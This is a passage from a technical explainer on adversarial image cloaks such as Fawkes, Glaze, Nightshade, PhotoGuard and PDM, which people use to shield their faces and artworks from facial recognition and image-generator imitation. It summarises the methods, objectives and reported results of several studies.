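The street camera's picture has no cloak, so it gets the wrong name only because the tracker had built its recognition model from cloaked pictures.

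In the set-up that Shan and colleagues tested most, the tracker keeps a ready-made extractor, adds a final layer and trains that layer on the scraped photographs. Training divides the feature space into regions, one for each name. Alice's cloaked photographs all lie near the target, so training assigns her name to the region there. No photograph labelled "Alice" lies near the features of her real face, so training assigns those features to the person whose photographs are nearest. When the street camera's picture of Alice lands there, the system returns that person's name.

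This works only if someone else in the system is close enough to the uncloaked face. Suppose Alice's uncloaked face is 1.0 away from her cloaked photographs. If Bob's photographs are 0.8 away from her uncloaked face, a system that matches faces by distance will identify her as Bob. If the only other person in the system is 1.3 away, it will still identify her as Alice, because her cloaked photographs are the closest match.

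Shan and colleagues tested this by building small recognition systems with two to ten people, drawn from a set of 65 public figures. Alice and the tracker used the same extractor. The systems misidentified 68% of the uncloaked photographs when they contained two people, and over 99% when they contained more than six.

Those numbers are about what a very simple model predicts. In this model, every other person independently has a 68% chance of being closer to Alice's real features than her cloaked photographs are. The probability that at least one of six people is closer is then 1 − 0.32⁶, or 99.9%. Real faces are not independent, but the calculation shows why protection rises so fast with the first few people.

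A tracker with thousands of people in its system easily meets the condition, but a doorbell camera that only has to tell two housemates apart may not.

Some systems look up stored pictures instead of training a classifier. If such a system rejects weak matches, Alice needs no neighbours, because a face too far from every stored picture gets no name. If it instead lists the 50 nearest pictures, her cloak works only if 50 pictures of other people are closer to the face being looked up than any of her own.

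### One cloak for all of a person's photographs

Computing a new cloak for every picture is slow. Zhong and Deng timed three such methods at 1.65 to 3.5 seconds per photograph on a graphics processor and 6.7 to 41 seconds on an ordinary processor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Protego* that it can take minutes, even with a graphics processor. The number of steps and surrogates probably explains much of the difference. These delays matter little for a single portrait, but they rule the method out for video.

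OPOM, short for "one person one mask", computes a single pattern that Alice can add to any photograph of herself. Zhong and Deng designed it for the picture submitted for matching. The program takes up to ten of her pictures and looks for one δ that works on all of them:

maximise the sum over i of dist(Φ(xᵢ + δ), H), with no colour value changing by more than 8/255.

H stands for the region of feature space that Alice's face occupies. OPOM's most successful version takes H to be the convex hull of her photographs' feature vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with no negative weights. For two photographs, this is the line segment between their feature vectors. The program takes 16 signed-gradient steps. At each step, it finds the point of H closest to each cloaked photograph's features and adjusts the cloak to move them away from that point. Moving each photograph away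 from only its own original features would be simpler, but could leave it close to another of her pictures.

Zhong and Deng count a photograph as protected if the closest stored picture shows somebody else. Averaged across six recognition models, cloaks computed on a model called ArcFace protected 71% of ordinary people's photographs with the simpler method and 76.5% with the convex hull method. For celebrities, the figures were 51% and 59%.

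A mask made from ten pictures of a person doesn't protect every new photograph of them. Zhong and Deng found that protection tended to fail when the new photograph had a very different pose or lighting, or when something covered part of the face. In their comparison, methods that compute a new cloak for each photograph protected more photographs than OPOM did. OPOM's advantage is that cloaking a new photograph only requires adding the existing mask.

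Reusing one mask also causes a problem when a stored photograph and a new one both carry it. The mask moves the features of both to the same wrong place, so the photographs still match. In OPOM's tests with ArcFace, this reduced average protection from 76.5% to 17.5%. Zhong and Deng then computed five different masks per person, which brought average protection back up to 79% when both photographs were masked. Against uncloaked stored photographs, however, it dropped to 65% with five masks and 54% with ten.

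Protego tackles the same problem through the objective. Its loss has one term that penalises similarity between cloaked and uncloaked photographs, and another that pushes the cloaked photographs apart from one another. The second term uses the matrix of dot products between their feature vectors, whose determinant measures how much volume the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the determinant is

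1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c².

The determinant is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones. Protego minimises its negative logarithm, which grows without limit as the vectors become more similar. This strongly penalises cloaks that make the extractor produce similar vectors for Alice's pictures.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 20 celebrities in a database of about 41,000 pictures. If the database held K pictures of a person, they retrieved the K pictures nearest to a query and measured the percentage that showed that person. The average was 71.7% without cloaks, at most 1.05% with cloaks on only the query or only the stored pictures, and 18.1% with cloaks on both. When they cloaked both but removed the term that spreads the pictures out, the average was 78.5%, which is worse than using no cloak. Someone who cloaks all their photographs without spreading them out in this way may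 therefore make them easier to collect.

Protego also adjusts its pattern for pose. It stores the pattern on a flattened map where each spot always corresponds to the same part of the face, such as the tip of the nose or the left ear. For each new photograph, a separate network estimates how the map fits the face, and the program bends the pattern to match. This takes 93 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card.

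Making the pattern takes dozens of photographs, however. Wang and colleagues describe the number of training photographs as small, but the four celebrities whose counts they list had between 67 and 81 each. The visible change is also larger than in Fawkes. Protego lets each colour value change by about 16/255 and allows an average DSSIM of 0.025, more than three times Fawkes's limit.

Yahn and colleagues need only one photograph. Their program, FaceCloak, computes its feature vector and passes that to a face generator, which produces eight synthetic pictures of the same person with different expressions, poses and lighting. The program then computes one pattern over these eight. It uses two other people as reference points, the most and the least similar to the user in a collection of faces, and minimises

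distance to the least similar person − distance to the most similar person,

averaged over the synthetic pictures. The search takes ten signed steps of 2/255. In a test of the number of steps, average protection rose from 37.9% after two steps to 57.6% after four and 75.0% after ten, and then levelled off.

The synthetic pictures seem to be good enough. Patterns made from eight real photographs did slightly better on the surrogate but no better on other models. Protection was 68.8% with two synthetic pictures and 75.0% with eight, and increasing the number to 64 added less than a percentage point.

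Nearly all of FaceCloak's lead over OPOM on ordinary people's photographs comes from allowing larger pixel changes. Averaged over three surrogates and six recognition models, FaceCloak protected 86.8% of these photographs, while OPOM's own tables give a corresponding average of 74.8%. OPOM keeps every colour value within 8/255 of the original, whereas FaceCloak allows 32/255 around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely textured areas. Without these exceptions, FaceCloak protected 76.6%. On celebrities' photographs the method itself seems to contribute much more, because FaceCloak reaches 81.0% without the exceptions, against 59% for OPOM.

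Yahn and colleagues measure protection with cloaked queries and uncloaked stored pictures, the arrangement that best suits a reusable pattern. FaceCloak's objective does not keep cloaked pictures apart, so a user who posts many photographs with the same pattern would probably see the clustering found by Zhong and Deng and by Wang and colleagues. A simpler risk is that OPOM and FaceCloak add the same numbers to every photograph. Anyone who obtains one picture both with and without its cloak can subtract one from the other to recover most of the pattern, then subtract that from the other photographs.

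## What changes when the model generates images instead of recognising faces?

An image generator's features are harder to shift than a face extractor's, because they must hold enough information to rebuild an entire picture, while a face extractor only has to keep what distinguishes one person from another. But a smaller shift can be enough, because a generator has no match threshold, and even a modest change in the features alters the pictures it produces.

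### Latent diffusion

Most cloaks against generators target latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that anyone can download and modify. In these models, an encoder E compresses a picture x into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, z = E(x), so it does the job of the feature extractor Φ. A denoiser creates or alters latents, and a decoder turns them back into pictures.

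Stable Diffusion 1.5 compresses a 512 by 512 pixel picture from 786,432 colour values to a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. That is a 48-fold reduction, but the latent is still 128 times as long as a FaceNet vector.

Salman and colleagues describe how the denoiser learns. A program adds random noise n to the latent of a real picture:

z_t = α_t · z + σ_t · n

The step number t sets the proportions of picture and noise. The denoiser receives z_t, t and an encoding of the picture's caption, and outputs a prediction of the noise, n̂. If θ stands for the denoiser's weights, training minimises the prediction error

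L(x, θ) = average over t and n of ‖n̂ − n‖².

To create a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with the prompt guiding every prediction. The decoder then converts the final latent into an image. To edit a photograph, the program starts from a noisy version of that photograph's latent instead.

Personalisation minimises the same error on a few new pictures. Pictures of a person might be captioned "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that the model learns to associate with the face. The DreamBooth method retrains the denoiser itself, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Textual inversion learns only a vector for a new word.

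### Why these features are harder to shift

Shan and colleagues argue in the Glaze paper that a face extractor's features mainly represent identity, whereas a generator's features also represent objects, positions, colours and style. A cloak that shifts all of these at once uses most of its allowed pixel change on things the artist doesn't need to hide. Earlier experiments had also found that attacks that easily fool classifiers work much less well on autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress a picture and rebuild it.

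The training goal probably explains part of this. A cloaked picture looks almost the same as the original, so a network doesn't need very different latents to rebuild both accurately. But the training goal is applied only to the pictures used in training, so a search can still find small changes that alter the latents a lot.

To test how much this matters, Shan and colleagues adapted Fawkes to art. They used the generator's own feature extractor and the same LPIPS budget as Glaze, and pushed each artwork towards a randomly chosen work by another artist. Artists judged the protection successful in only 41.0% of cases. LowKey, which has no target, and Salman and colleagues' PhotoGuard both did worse.

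A partial shift in features can be more effective against an image generator than against a face recognition system. If a cloak shifts a face's features only part of the way, the recognition system may still return the right name, in which case the cloak fails. A generator that has learned a partly shifted style produces a blend of two styles. Someone copying the artist needs a picture that is both good and recognisably in the artist's style, so an incoherent blend may be useless to them.

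This also helps artists who have already posted uncloaked work. Even when only a quarter of an artist's pictures in the training set were cloaked, artists rated the protection successful 87.2% of the time. By contrast, in a face database that looks up the nearest stored picture, a single uncloaked photograph may be enough for a match.

### Glaze, step by step

Glaze first chooses a target style. It computes the centroid of the artist's works and the centroid of a few pictures in each candidate style, then ranks the candidates by the distance between their centroids and the artist's. It picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles. The original tests had 1,119 candidates, so about 280 qualified.

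Fawkes chooses the most distant candidate as its target, while Glaze chooses a style that is neither very close to the artist's own nor very far from it. A nearby style could fail even if the image's features moved all the way to the target, because similar styles, such as Fauvism and Impressionism, often look alike to an untrained eye. According to Martin and colleagues, a very different style would require too much visible noise. The artist should use the same target for every work, so that the copier's model learns one wrong style.

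Next, Glaze uses an image model to make a style-transferred copy of each artwork. The copy keeps the subject and composition but changes the style, for example to that of a Van Gogh oil painting. This copy serves as the target image.

Using a style-transferred copy as the target puts more of the cloak's limited change into style. Suppose two artworks differ by 4 units in content and 3 in style, so they are 5 apart, and the budget lets a cloak move the features by 1 unit. Moving one artwork's features straight towards the other's changes content by 0.8 and style by 0.6. A style-transferred copy has the same content as the original, so moving towards it changes style by the full unit. Real features don't separate this neatly, but Glaze doesn't need to identify which of them encode style, because the cloak moves the features towards the copy's.

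Finally, Glaze computes the cloak δ by minimising

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0),

where x_T is the style-transferred copy, α is the weight of the penalty and p is the budget, normally 0.05. The penalty works as it does in Fawkes. The search takes 500 steps of Adam. It averaged 1.2 minutes per artwork on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

### The original test of Glaze

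Shan and colleagues played the role of someone copying an artist. Four working artists each gave them 26 to 34 unpublished pieces, and the researchers added works by 195 historical artists from WikiArt, a public collection. For each artist, a program captioned the pictures and added the artist's name to the captions. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80% of the pictures for 3,000 steps and generated new ones from the captions of the remaining 20%.

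People judged the protection for 13 of the artists, the four working ones and nine historical ones. Most participants were artists themselves. Each saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The protection rate is the share of ratings in the top two categories, "successful" and "very successful".

The protection rate was 93.3% with Glaze and 4.6% without a cloak, so the raters were not simply rejecting every generated image. Glaze differs from the adapted Fawkes mainly in its target image, which probably explains most of the rise from the adapted Fawkes's 41.0%.

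An automatic measure gave similar results. It used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to rank the most likely genres for each imitation, and counted the imitation as failed if the artist's genre was not in the top three. The share of failed imitations rose from 2.4% to 96.0%.

With DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator, artists rated about 97% of the imitations as failures when Glaze was used. They rated around 30% as failures even without Glaze, because the generator was bad at copying, so the uncloaked figure is needed to judge Glaze's effect.

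Someone copying an artist's style can also generate many pictures and keep the best. Shan and colleagues generated 100 pictures per prompt and used CLIP to look for any that matched the artist's genre. They found at least one match in 4.3% of cases, usually a picture of lower quality. Over 94% of the artists still considered the protection successful.

In the main test, the artist and the copier used the same feature extractor, and the copier made no attempt to remove the cloak.

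### Nightshade and the wrong concept

Glaze tries to leave a picture's content alone, whereas Nightshade changes the content that the model learns from it. In the procedure Martin and colleagues describe, the user picks a concept, such as "dog", and a different one, such as "cat". A generator produces a picture of a cat, and the program alters a dog photograph to bring its features closer to that picture's while limiting the visible change. People and ordinary classifiers still recognise a dog, and the caption still says "dog", but a generator trained on the pair receives features closer to a cat's. After training on enough such pairs, the generator starts to produce something else when asked for a dog.

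Even in a training set of billions of pictures, many individual concepts appear in relatively few. According to Martin and colleagues, even tens of altered pictures can significantly change what a model learns about a concept. The damage also spreads to related words, such as "puppy" and "wolf".

Nightshade does little for an artist who is mainly worried about someone using 20 of their pictures to copy their work. It works only if many altered pictures labelled with the same word enter the same training set, and it then affects everyone who uses that word in a prompt. It works better as a deterrent to companies that scrape pictures without permission.

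### Attacking the encoder or the denoiser

Other tools try to make a picture useless to a generator altogether. PhotoGuard does this through the encoder:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖² over δ, with no colour value changing by more than ε.

The target z_target can be the latent of a plain grey picture. If the search succeeds, the editing model starts from something close to grey, but it still follows the prompt. In the tennis-to-wedding example from Salman and colleagues, the model drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws.

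Their second version targets the finished picture by replacing E with the entire editing process and z_target with an unwanted output, such as a grey picture. In the same example, the wedding suits disappeared. Passing the gradient back through every denoising step required more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues used only a few of the steps.

Tests of both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared 60 edits of cloaked photographs with edits of the originals. The average structural similarity (SSIM) between the two sets was 0.58 for the encoder version and 0.50 for the version that needs more computation, compared with 0.75 for random noise of equal strength.

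AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, designed for artworks, targets the denoiser instead:

maximise L(x + δ, θ) over δ, subject to a similar limit.

L is the error that training tries to reduce. It is an average over all noise levels and all possible noise. The program can't compute this average exactly, so at each step it draws one random noise level t and one random noise sample n. It then moves every colour value by 1/255 in the direction that increases the error for that draw. Liang and colleagues used 40 steps. Unlearnable examples instead use pixel changes that reduce the training error.

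*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) combined the two approaches by pulling the latent towards a target while raising the denoiser's error. Liang and Wu wanted one cloak to work against several ways of imitating a painting, and reported that cloaks made with the combined loss transferred between imitation methods much better than earlier ones did.

AdvDM computes its cloak against fixed weights θ, but personalisation changes those weights. Anti-DreamBooth accounts for this change. In the version that Park, Kang and Ahn tested in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), the program fine-tunes a copy of the generator for three steps, then changes the image in six signed-gradient steps to raise the updated copy's error, and repeats this 50 times. The objective becomes L(x + δ, θ_k), where θ_k is the copy's weights in round k.

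Park and colleagues compared these methods on 20 people and 20 artists, using four pictures of each person and four by each artist. Every method could change each colour value by up to 12/255. They cloaked the pictures, used them to personalise Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, and generated 16 new pictures per person or artist. Their face score is the share of generated pictures with a detectable face, multiplied by how closely those faces match the real person. The style score measures similarity to the artist's own work. Lower scores mean better protection.

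| Method | Part attacked | Seconds per picture | Face score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloak | – | – | 0.443 | 0.379 |
| PhotoGuard | Encoder | 4.3 | 0.151 | 0.254 |
| Mist | Both | 11.3 | 0.152 | 0.263 |
| AdvDM | Denoiser | 11.1 | 0.345 | 0.359 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Denoiser, during fine-tuning | 92.4 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

PhotoGuard, designed to disrupt editing, did better here than the two methods designed to disrupt learning. Mist's extra term for the denoiser made almost no difference.

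These rankings don't hold everywhere, so an artist can't safely choose a tool from either one alone. PhotoGuard did badly in the Glaze comparison, but Shan and colleagues had it shrink the features towards zero, while Park and colleagues gave it a target picture and allowed a more visible change. AdvDM barely lowers the style score in the table, but it was one of the two most successful methods by the same measure when Kang and colleagues cloaked artworks for PATINA. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and personalised it on one artwork at a time.

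### Why a larger error is not enough

If the denoiser's error is what teaches the model, a cloak that increases it most might seem the best. Park and colleagues found otherwise. They studied the residual r = n̂ − n, the difference between the predicted and the actual noise, which determines how fine-tuning adjusts the weights. AdvDM's objective produced the longest residuals of any they compared, with an average length of 57.4 against 40.5 for uncloaked faces. But it reduced the face score only from 0.406 to 0.346. (These scores come from ten of the 20 people.)

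Their explanation, taken from earlier work, is that a model fine-tuned on cloaked pictures learns to correct for the errors the cloak causes, then applies the same correction when it generates. These corrections add up to a strong, consistent mistake only if the errors point in the same direction across pictures.

Their own objective provides that direction. They take the residual of a fixed target image, average it over many noise samples to get r_target, and maximise

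(r · r_target) / ‖r_target‖,

which is the length of r measured along the target's direction.

Matching r to r_target exactly can backfire. If r already has length 3 in the right direction and r_target has length 1, matching shrinks r to length 1 and so lowers the error that the cloak should raise. In the experiment, exact matching gave a face score of 0.360, while the new objective gave 0.069 with the same target and budget.

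### Networks that produce cloaks

All these methods run a new search for every picture. Park and colleagues replaced the search with a small diffusion model, the protective diffusion model (PDM), which they trained to generate cloaks. Given a photograph, PDM starts from random noise and refines it into a cloak over 50 steps. It does this without running the generator it protects against or computing a gradient.

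The researchers trained PDM in two stages. First, they used the search described above to make 10,000 cloaks, half for faces and half for artworks, and trained PDM to imitate them. They then trained it directly on the objective, applying random compression, resizing or noise to many of the cloaked pictures so that PDM would learn to make cloaks that survive light processing. Training took about 34 hours of graphics-card time in total and does not have to be repeated for each new user.

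PDM takes 1.04 seconds per picture, while the search it learned from takes 10.4, so an album of 200 photographs takes about three and a half minutes instead of 35. In the comparison above, PDM reduced the face score to 0.061 and the style score to 0.156, the best results among the ten methods tested. Many of the pictures generated from its cloaked photographs turned into repetitive texture.

PDM's cloaks were also the most visible on faces, with an average LPIPS of 0.244. When Park and colleagues weakened them until the LPIPS fell to 0.191, lower than for all but one of the other methods, the face score was still only 0.084.

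Two earlier tools need only one step. RID passes the photograph once through a network trained against several surrogates, and FastProtect chooses from a set of precomputed patterns based on the image's latent. Of the two, Park and colleagues tested only RID. RID took 0.26 seconds and gave a face score of 0.362, not far below the 0.443 for uncloaked photographs. Its style score was almost the same as with no cloak, though the released network was trained only on faces. PDM can also run faster. With five steps, it took 0.16 seconds and still beat the other nine methods.

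RID's weakness probably comes more from its training objective than from its use of a single pass. Park and colleagues trained a one-pass version of PDM with the same objective and data as the full version. The generated faces had an average cosine similarity to the real person of 0.138, compared with 0.118 for the full PDM and 0.380 for RID, though RID's figure comes from a larger set of people. The extra steps helped more on artworks, where the style score was 0.228 for the one-pass version and 0.145 for the full PDM.

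### Averages hide unprotected artworks

All the scores above are averages. Kang and colleagues measured how much protection varies from one artwork to another. Their score is 0 if a model trained on the cloaked artwork copies the style as well as one trained on the original, and 1 if it does no better than a model that has never seen the artwork.

Results vary partly by chance because personalisation involves random choices fixed by a number called the seed. Kang and colleagues therefore trained with three different seeds on each of 100 artworks, using six cloaking methods at nine strengths. The standard deviation across artworks was 1.6 to 1.9 times that across seeds, depending on which of three automatic scores they used, and it was larger in all 162 combinations of method, strength and score.

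By one style measure, scores varied across artworks with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the raters' threshold for protection was 0.40. If a method averaged 0.60 and its scores followed a bell curve with that spread, about 19% of artworks would still fall below the threshold.

Differences in cloak visibility explain only a small part of the spread across artworks. When Kang and colleagues compared artworks at the same LPIPS of 0.10, the spread fell by only 10% to 19%. They found that two artworks with similar texture and equally visible cloaks from the same method scored 0.95 and 0.02.

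An artwork that is hard to protect with one method tends to be hard to protect with the others. A single common factor accounted for about half the variation across methods and strengths. The differences remain when an artist posts several works together. When a copier trained on four or five works by the same artist, protection varied about as much between artists as it had between single artworks.

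The shared difficulty makes the problem predictable. If an artist relied on a method's average score, 19.2% of artworks would seem protected but fall below the threshold on one style measure. PATINA's predictor, which uses the artwork and its cloaked version without personalising a model, reduced this to 12.8% with about an eighth of the computation of a personalisation run. Personalising a model once and checking the result still left 9.5%, because a run with another seed could give a different result.

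### Which generators have researchers tested?

Most of this evidence comes from old generators. Salman and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on version 2.1, the newest release in December 2022, as well as on DALL·E-mega and a commercial imitation service whose model they didn't know. The 2026 studies of PDM and PATINA also rely on versions 1.5 and 2.1, with some tests on SDXL, a later model in the same family. Kang, Park and Ahn were still using version 2.1 to study Mist in October 2026 (*Beyond User-Side Defenses*).

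Newer generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image replace the older denoiser with a transformer, a network that processes pieces of the picture and the text together, and many of them learn from a different training signal. Kang and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to these models. Many new image editors can also take a person from one photograph and place them in a new scene without any fine-tuning, so a cloak that only disrupts fine-tuning may offer no protection against them.

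Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, tested two such editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, both of which anyone can download. They recomputed PhotoGuard's encoder cloak for each editor and compared it with two methods that target attention, the mechanism through which the editor draws details from the supplied photograph. For each piece of the new picture, attention assigns a weight to every piece of the photograph. DeContext reduces the total weight given to the photograph. VETO spreads the weights out by maximising their entropy,

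H = −Σ A · log A,

where A runs over the weights between the two pictures, in both directions. With four pieces and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17, and the editor draws almost entirely on one piece. With four equal weights it is 1.39, and the editor gets a blur of everything.

The table shows how often human judges considered an edit successful, meaning that it followed the instruction and kept the person or object recognisable. Each figure is based on 150 edits, which either changed something in the original scene or moved the subject to a new one.

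| Cloak | FLUX.2, same scene | FLUX.2, new scene | FIBO-Edit, same scene | FIBO-Edit, new scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| PhotoGuard (encoder) | 11.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% | 41.3% |
| DeContext | 38.0% | 50.7% | 20.0% | 34.7% |
| VETO | 0.7% | 7.3% | 12.7% | 16.7% |

The encoder loss from 2023 still works on FLUX.2, but it changes the image more visibly than VETO does, with an LPIPS of about 0.22 compared with 0.05 to 0.06. On FIBO-Edit, the encoder loss fails more often than not in same-scene edits, even when each colour value can change by up to 32/255. FIBO-Edit also works from a written description of the photograph, which may restore some of what the cloak hides. VETO also needs a stronger cloak on FIBO-Edit, with an LPIPS of about 0.25.

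Grebe and colleagues computed these cloaks with full access to each editor. Nasery and colleagues point out that most of the strongest editors are available only as commercial services. Nobody outside the companies can therefore compute a cloak for them this way.

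## Do cloaks work on models they were not computed for?

Cloaks often work on models that closely resemble the surrogate, the model they were computed for, but often fail on models with a different design. Someone posting a photograph usually can't find out which model will process it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat success on an unseen service as the most demanding test of a protection, whereas attack researchers learn most from studying an attacker with full access to the model.

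### Why separately trained models share some weaknesses

Separately trained face recognisers probably rely on some of the same faint patterns, because they are trained for the same task. The overlap is partial because the recognisers start from different random weights and may have different designs and training pictures.

The weighted sum of 37,632 colour values shows what happens when the overlap is partial. A change of 2/255 in every value moved that feature by 2.95, because each change matched the sign of its weight. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, and a fraction p of their signs agree with the first model's. Each disagreement cancels one agreement, so the same cloak moves the second model's feature by

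(2p − 1) × 2.95.

If 60% of the signs agree, the shift is 0.59, a fifth of the original effect. This is still about 39 times the effect of random noise, but it may be too small to move a face past a match threshold. If only half the signs agree, the shift is almost zero.

One example is the Fawkes cloaks that barely changed the features a second extractor produced from photographs. Shan and colleagues computed the cloaks on a DenseNet, a 121-layer network trained on 3.1 million photographs from the VGGFace2 collection. The second extractor was an InceptionResNet, a 572-layer network trained on a different collection, WebFace.

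### Surrogates that are hard to fool

Shan and colleagues responded by computing cloaks on adversarially trained surrogates. An ordinary surrogate's features are easy to move in many ways, including some that work only on that network. Adversarial training removes many of these, so the cloak has to use patterns that still affect the trained network's features. Other networks are more likely to rely on those patterns too.

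Shan and colleagues used four extractors, one for each combination of two designs and two photo collections. They trained each one for 10 more passes on pictures attacked with PGD, then used it to compute cloaks. They tested the cloaks on trackers that used each of the four ordinary extractors to recognise people from two sets of public figures. Protection was at least 95% in all 32 combinations and 100% in 27 of them. It was 100% when the tracker trained a whole network from scratch on photographs of 10,575 people, including the user's cloaked photographs.

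The advantage depends on how robust the tracker's model is. When the tracker's extractor had been through 20 passes of adversarial training and the surrogate only three, protection fell to 64%. Shan and colleagues restored it to 100% only by raising the DSSIM budget from 0.007 to more than 0.01.

### Several surrogates at once

Another remedy is to compute one cloak against several surrogate models together (an ensemble). This favors pixel changes that work on most of the surrogates over changes that work on only one.

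The weighted sum gives a rough estimate of the gain from using several surrogates. Suppose each surrogate's signs agree with the unknown model's 60% of the time, independently of the other surrogates. Using the majority sign of three surrogates raises the agreement to 64.8% and the shift from 0.59 to 0.87. With nine surrogates, the shift is 1.38. Real surrogates often share designs and training pictures, so their mistakes overlap and the gain is smaller.

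LowKey uses four feature extractors, one for each pairing of two 152-layer designs (IR and ResNet) with two training methods (ArcFace and CosFace). It maximizes the distance between the photograph's features and their original position in all four, minus a penalty based on LPIPS. The search takes 50 signed-gradient steps. It averaged 32 seconds per photograph on a graphics card, compared with 54 seconds for Fawkes.

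To choose the ensemble, Cherepanova and colleagues measured how well cloaks transferred between single extractors. They used eight, with a 50-layer and a 152-layer version of each design and both training methods for each version. They cloaked the gallery photographs of 100 people and searched for each person with an uncloaked one. Without cloaks, the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches about 97% of the time. With cloaks, the average was:

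- 0.4% on the extractor used to compute the cloak
- 12% on the other extractors of the same design
- 31% on extractors of the other design.

The surrogate's training method also mattered. When cloaks were computed on the 152-layer IR network trained with ArcFace, 34% of searches on the other seven extractors still succeeded. With the same network trained with CosFace, under 10% did.

With the full ensemble, between 0.6% and 5.5% of searches succeeded across the eight extractors, four of which were in the ensemble. On the four 50-layer extractors outside it, an average of 3.2% succeeded, compared with 7.6% for the best 152-layer surrogate used alone. These four extractors still shared their designs and training photographs with the ensemble, so the result is weak evidence about an unfamiliar network.

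### Cloaks that rely less on exact pixels

Momentum, random resizing and low-frequency patterns all make a cloak less dependent on fine details of the surrogate.

Momentum gives more weight to directions that persist from step to step, which are less likely to be quirks of the surrogate at a single point. The gain seems modest. In the figures that Yahn and colleagues reproduced, momentum raised PGD's average success rate by about five percentage points.

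With random resizing, the program scales the picture by a different amount before computing each gradient, so the cloak can't depend on how its pixels line up with the surrogate's input. Parlayıcı and colleagues prepared the same cloaked portraits for a recogniser in two ways, either shrinking the whole picture or aligning and cropping the face. They then measured the cosine similarity between each cloaked portrait and its original. For cloaks computed with momentum alone, switching between the two preparations changed the average similarity by 0.028 to 0.037, depending on the budget. With random resizing, it changed by no more than 0.011. This comparison tested a change in preparation, however, and a new network may still respond differently.

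A low-frequency cloak changes colour or brightness gradually over many pixels. A high-frequency one alternates from pixel to pixel, so even a slight blur averages much of it away. LowKey favours low frequencies by measuring the features of each cloaked picture before and after a blur, so a cloak that disappears under the blur scores nothing on the second measurement.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested cloaks against a recognition system that blurred every picture before matching. The system put the right person first for 84% to 90% of uncloaked people, depending on the extractor. It did so 13% to 23% of the time when the cloaks were computed without the blur, and at most 1% of the time when they were computed with it.

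### Trials on commercial face recognition

In 2020, Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes on three commercial services with 82 photographs of a co-author. They uploaded 50 cloaked photographs under that person's name, then asked each service to identify the person in the other 32, which were uncloaked. The table shows how often each service failed. When the uploaded photographs had no cloaks, none of the services failed.

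| Service | Cloaks from an ordinary surrogate | Cloaks from an adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

Shan and colleagues inferred that Azure trains a model on the uploaded photographs, which is the situation Fawkes was designed for. Rekognition compares similarity scores instead.

The perfect scores come from photographs of one person. Even if the 32 photographs counted as independent tests, a service that recognised this person 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. The trial did not measure how protection varies from one person to another. The companies have also had six years to change their models.

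Cherepanova and colleagues published a much larger test in 2021. They cloaked the gallery photographs of 100 people. For the comparison, they used the released Fawkes code at its strongest setting. The Rekognition gallery also held a million pictures of other people, while the Azure gallery held only the 530 people in the main collection. This time the table shows how often the services succeeded, so lower figures mean better protection.

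| Service and measure | Uncloaked gallery | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The two trials differ in too many ways to tell why Fawkes did so much worse in the second. Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the first used a gallery of only 50 pictures. The result for 100 people is the better guide for someone deciding whether to rely on Fawkes.

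LowKey was effective, but Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that it visibly alters skin texture and adds spots. Fawkes at its strongest setting can leave lines on the nose or something like a moustache. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised LowKey's penalty for visible change from 0.05 to 0.08, it protected fewer people, and Rekognition found 17.2% of them among its 50 closest matches instead of 2.4%.

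LowKey also did worse on large photographs. In a test with ten people and full-size pictures, Rekognition found the right person among the 50 closest matches 32.5% of the time, although Azure still found nobody. With a less visible cloak, made with 20 search steps instead of 50, Rekognition succeeded 59.5% of the time and Azure 30.5%. Cherepanova and colleagues blame the services' unknown detection, alignment and scaling, which affect large pictures more. Reducing the gallery from about 17 photographs per person to five lowered Rekognition's success rate from 32.5% to 11%.

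### Newer tests on face recognisers

Recent studies usually compute a cloak on three recognisers and test it on a fourth. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this in 2026 with 300 portraits, testing on each of four recognisers in turn and computing the cloak on the other three. They counted a cloaked portrait as protected if its similarity to the original fell below the recogniser's threshold. This is a strict test, because a real system would normally compare two different photographs.

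With ordinary face alignment and cropping, momentum cloaks protected about 0.5% of portraits when each colour value could change by up to 8/255. They protected 37% at 16/255 and 91% at 32/255. Cloaks can therefore transfer well to these recognisers, but this method needed changes far larger than the 8/255 many studies allow.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also tried three modern recognisers that no attack had used as a surrogate. On these, momentum cloaks lost 90% to 98% of their apparent protection once the system aligned the faces. This was because much of the apparent transfer between networks came from resizing the pictures in the same way.

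Most of the recognisers in these tests are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. A vision transformer instead divides the picture into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) found that transformers were significantly harder to mislead than convolutional networks, although its patterns had some effect on every model tested. The patterns were conspicuous and designed to be worn on the face, so the finding is only indirect evidence about faint cloaks on digital photographs.

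### From one image generator to another

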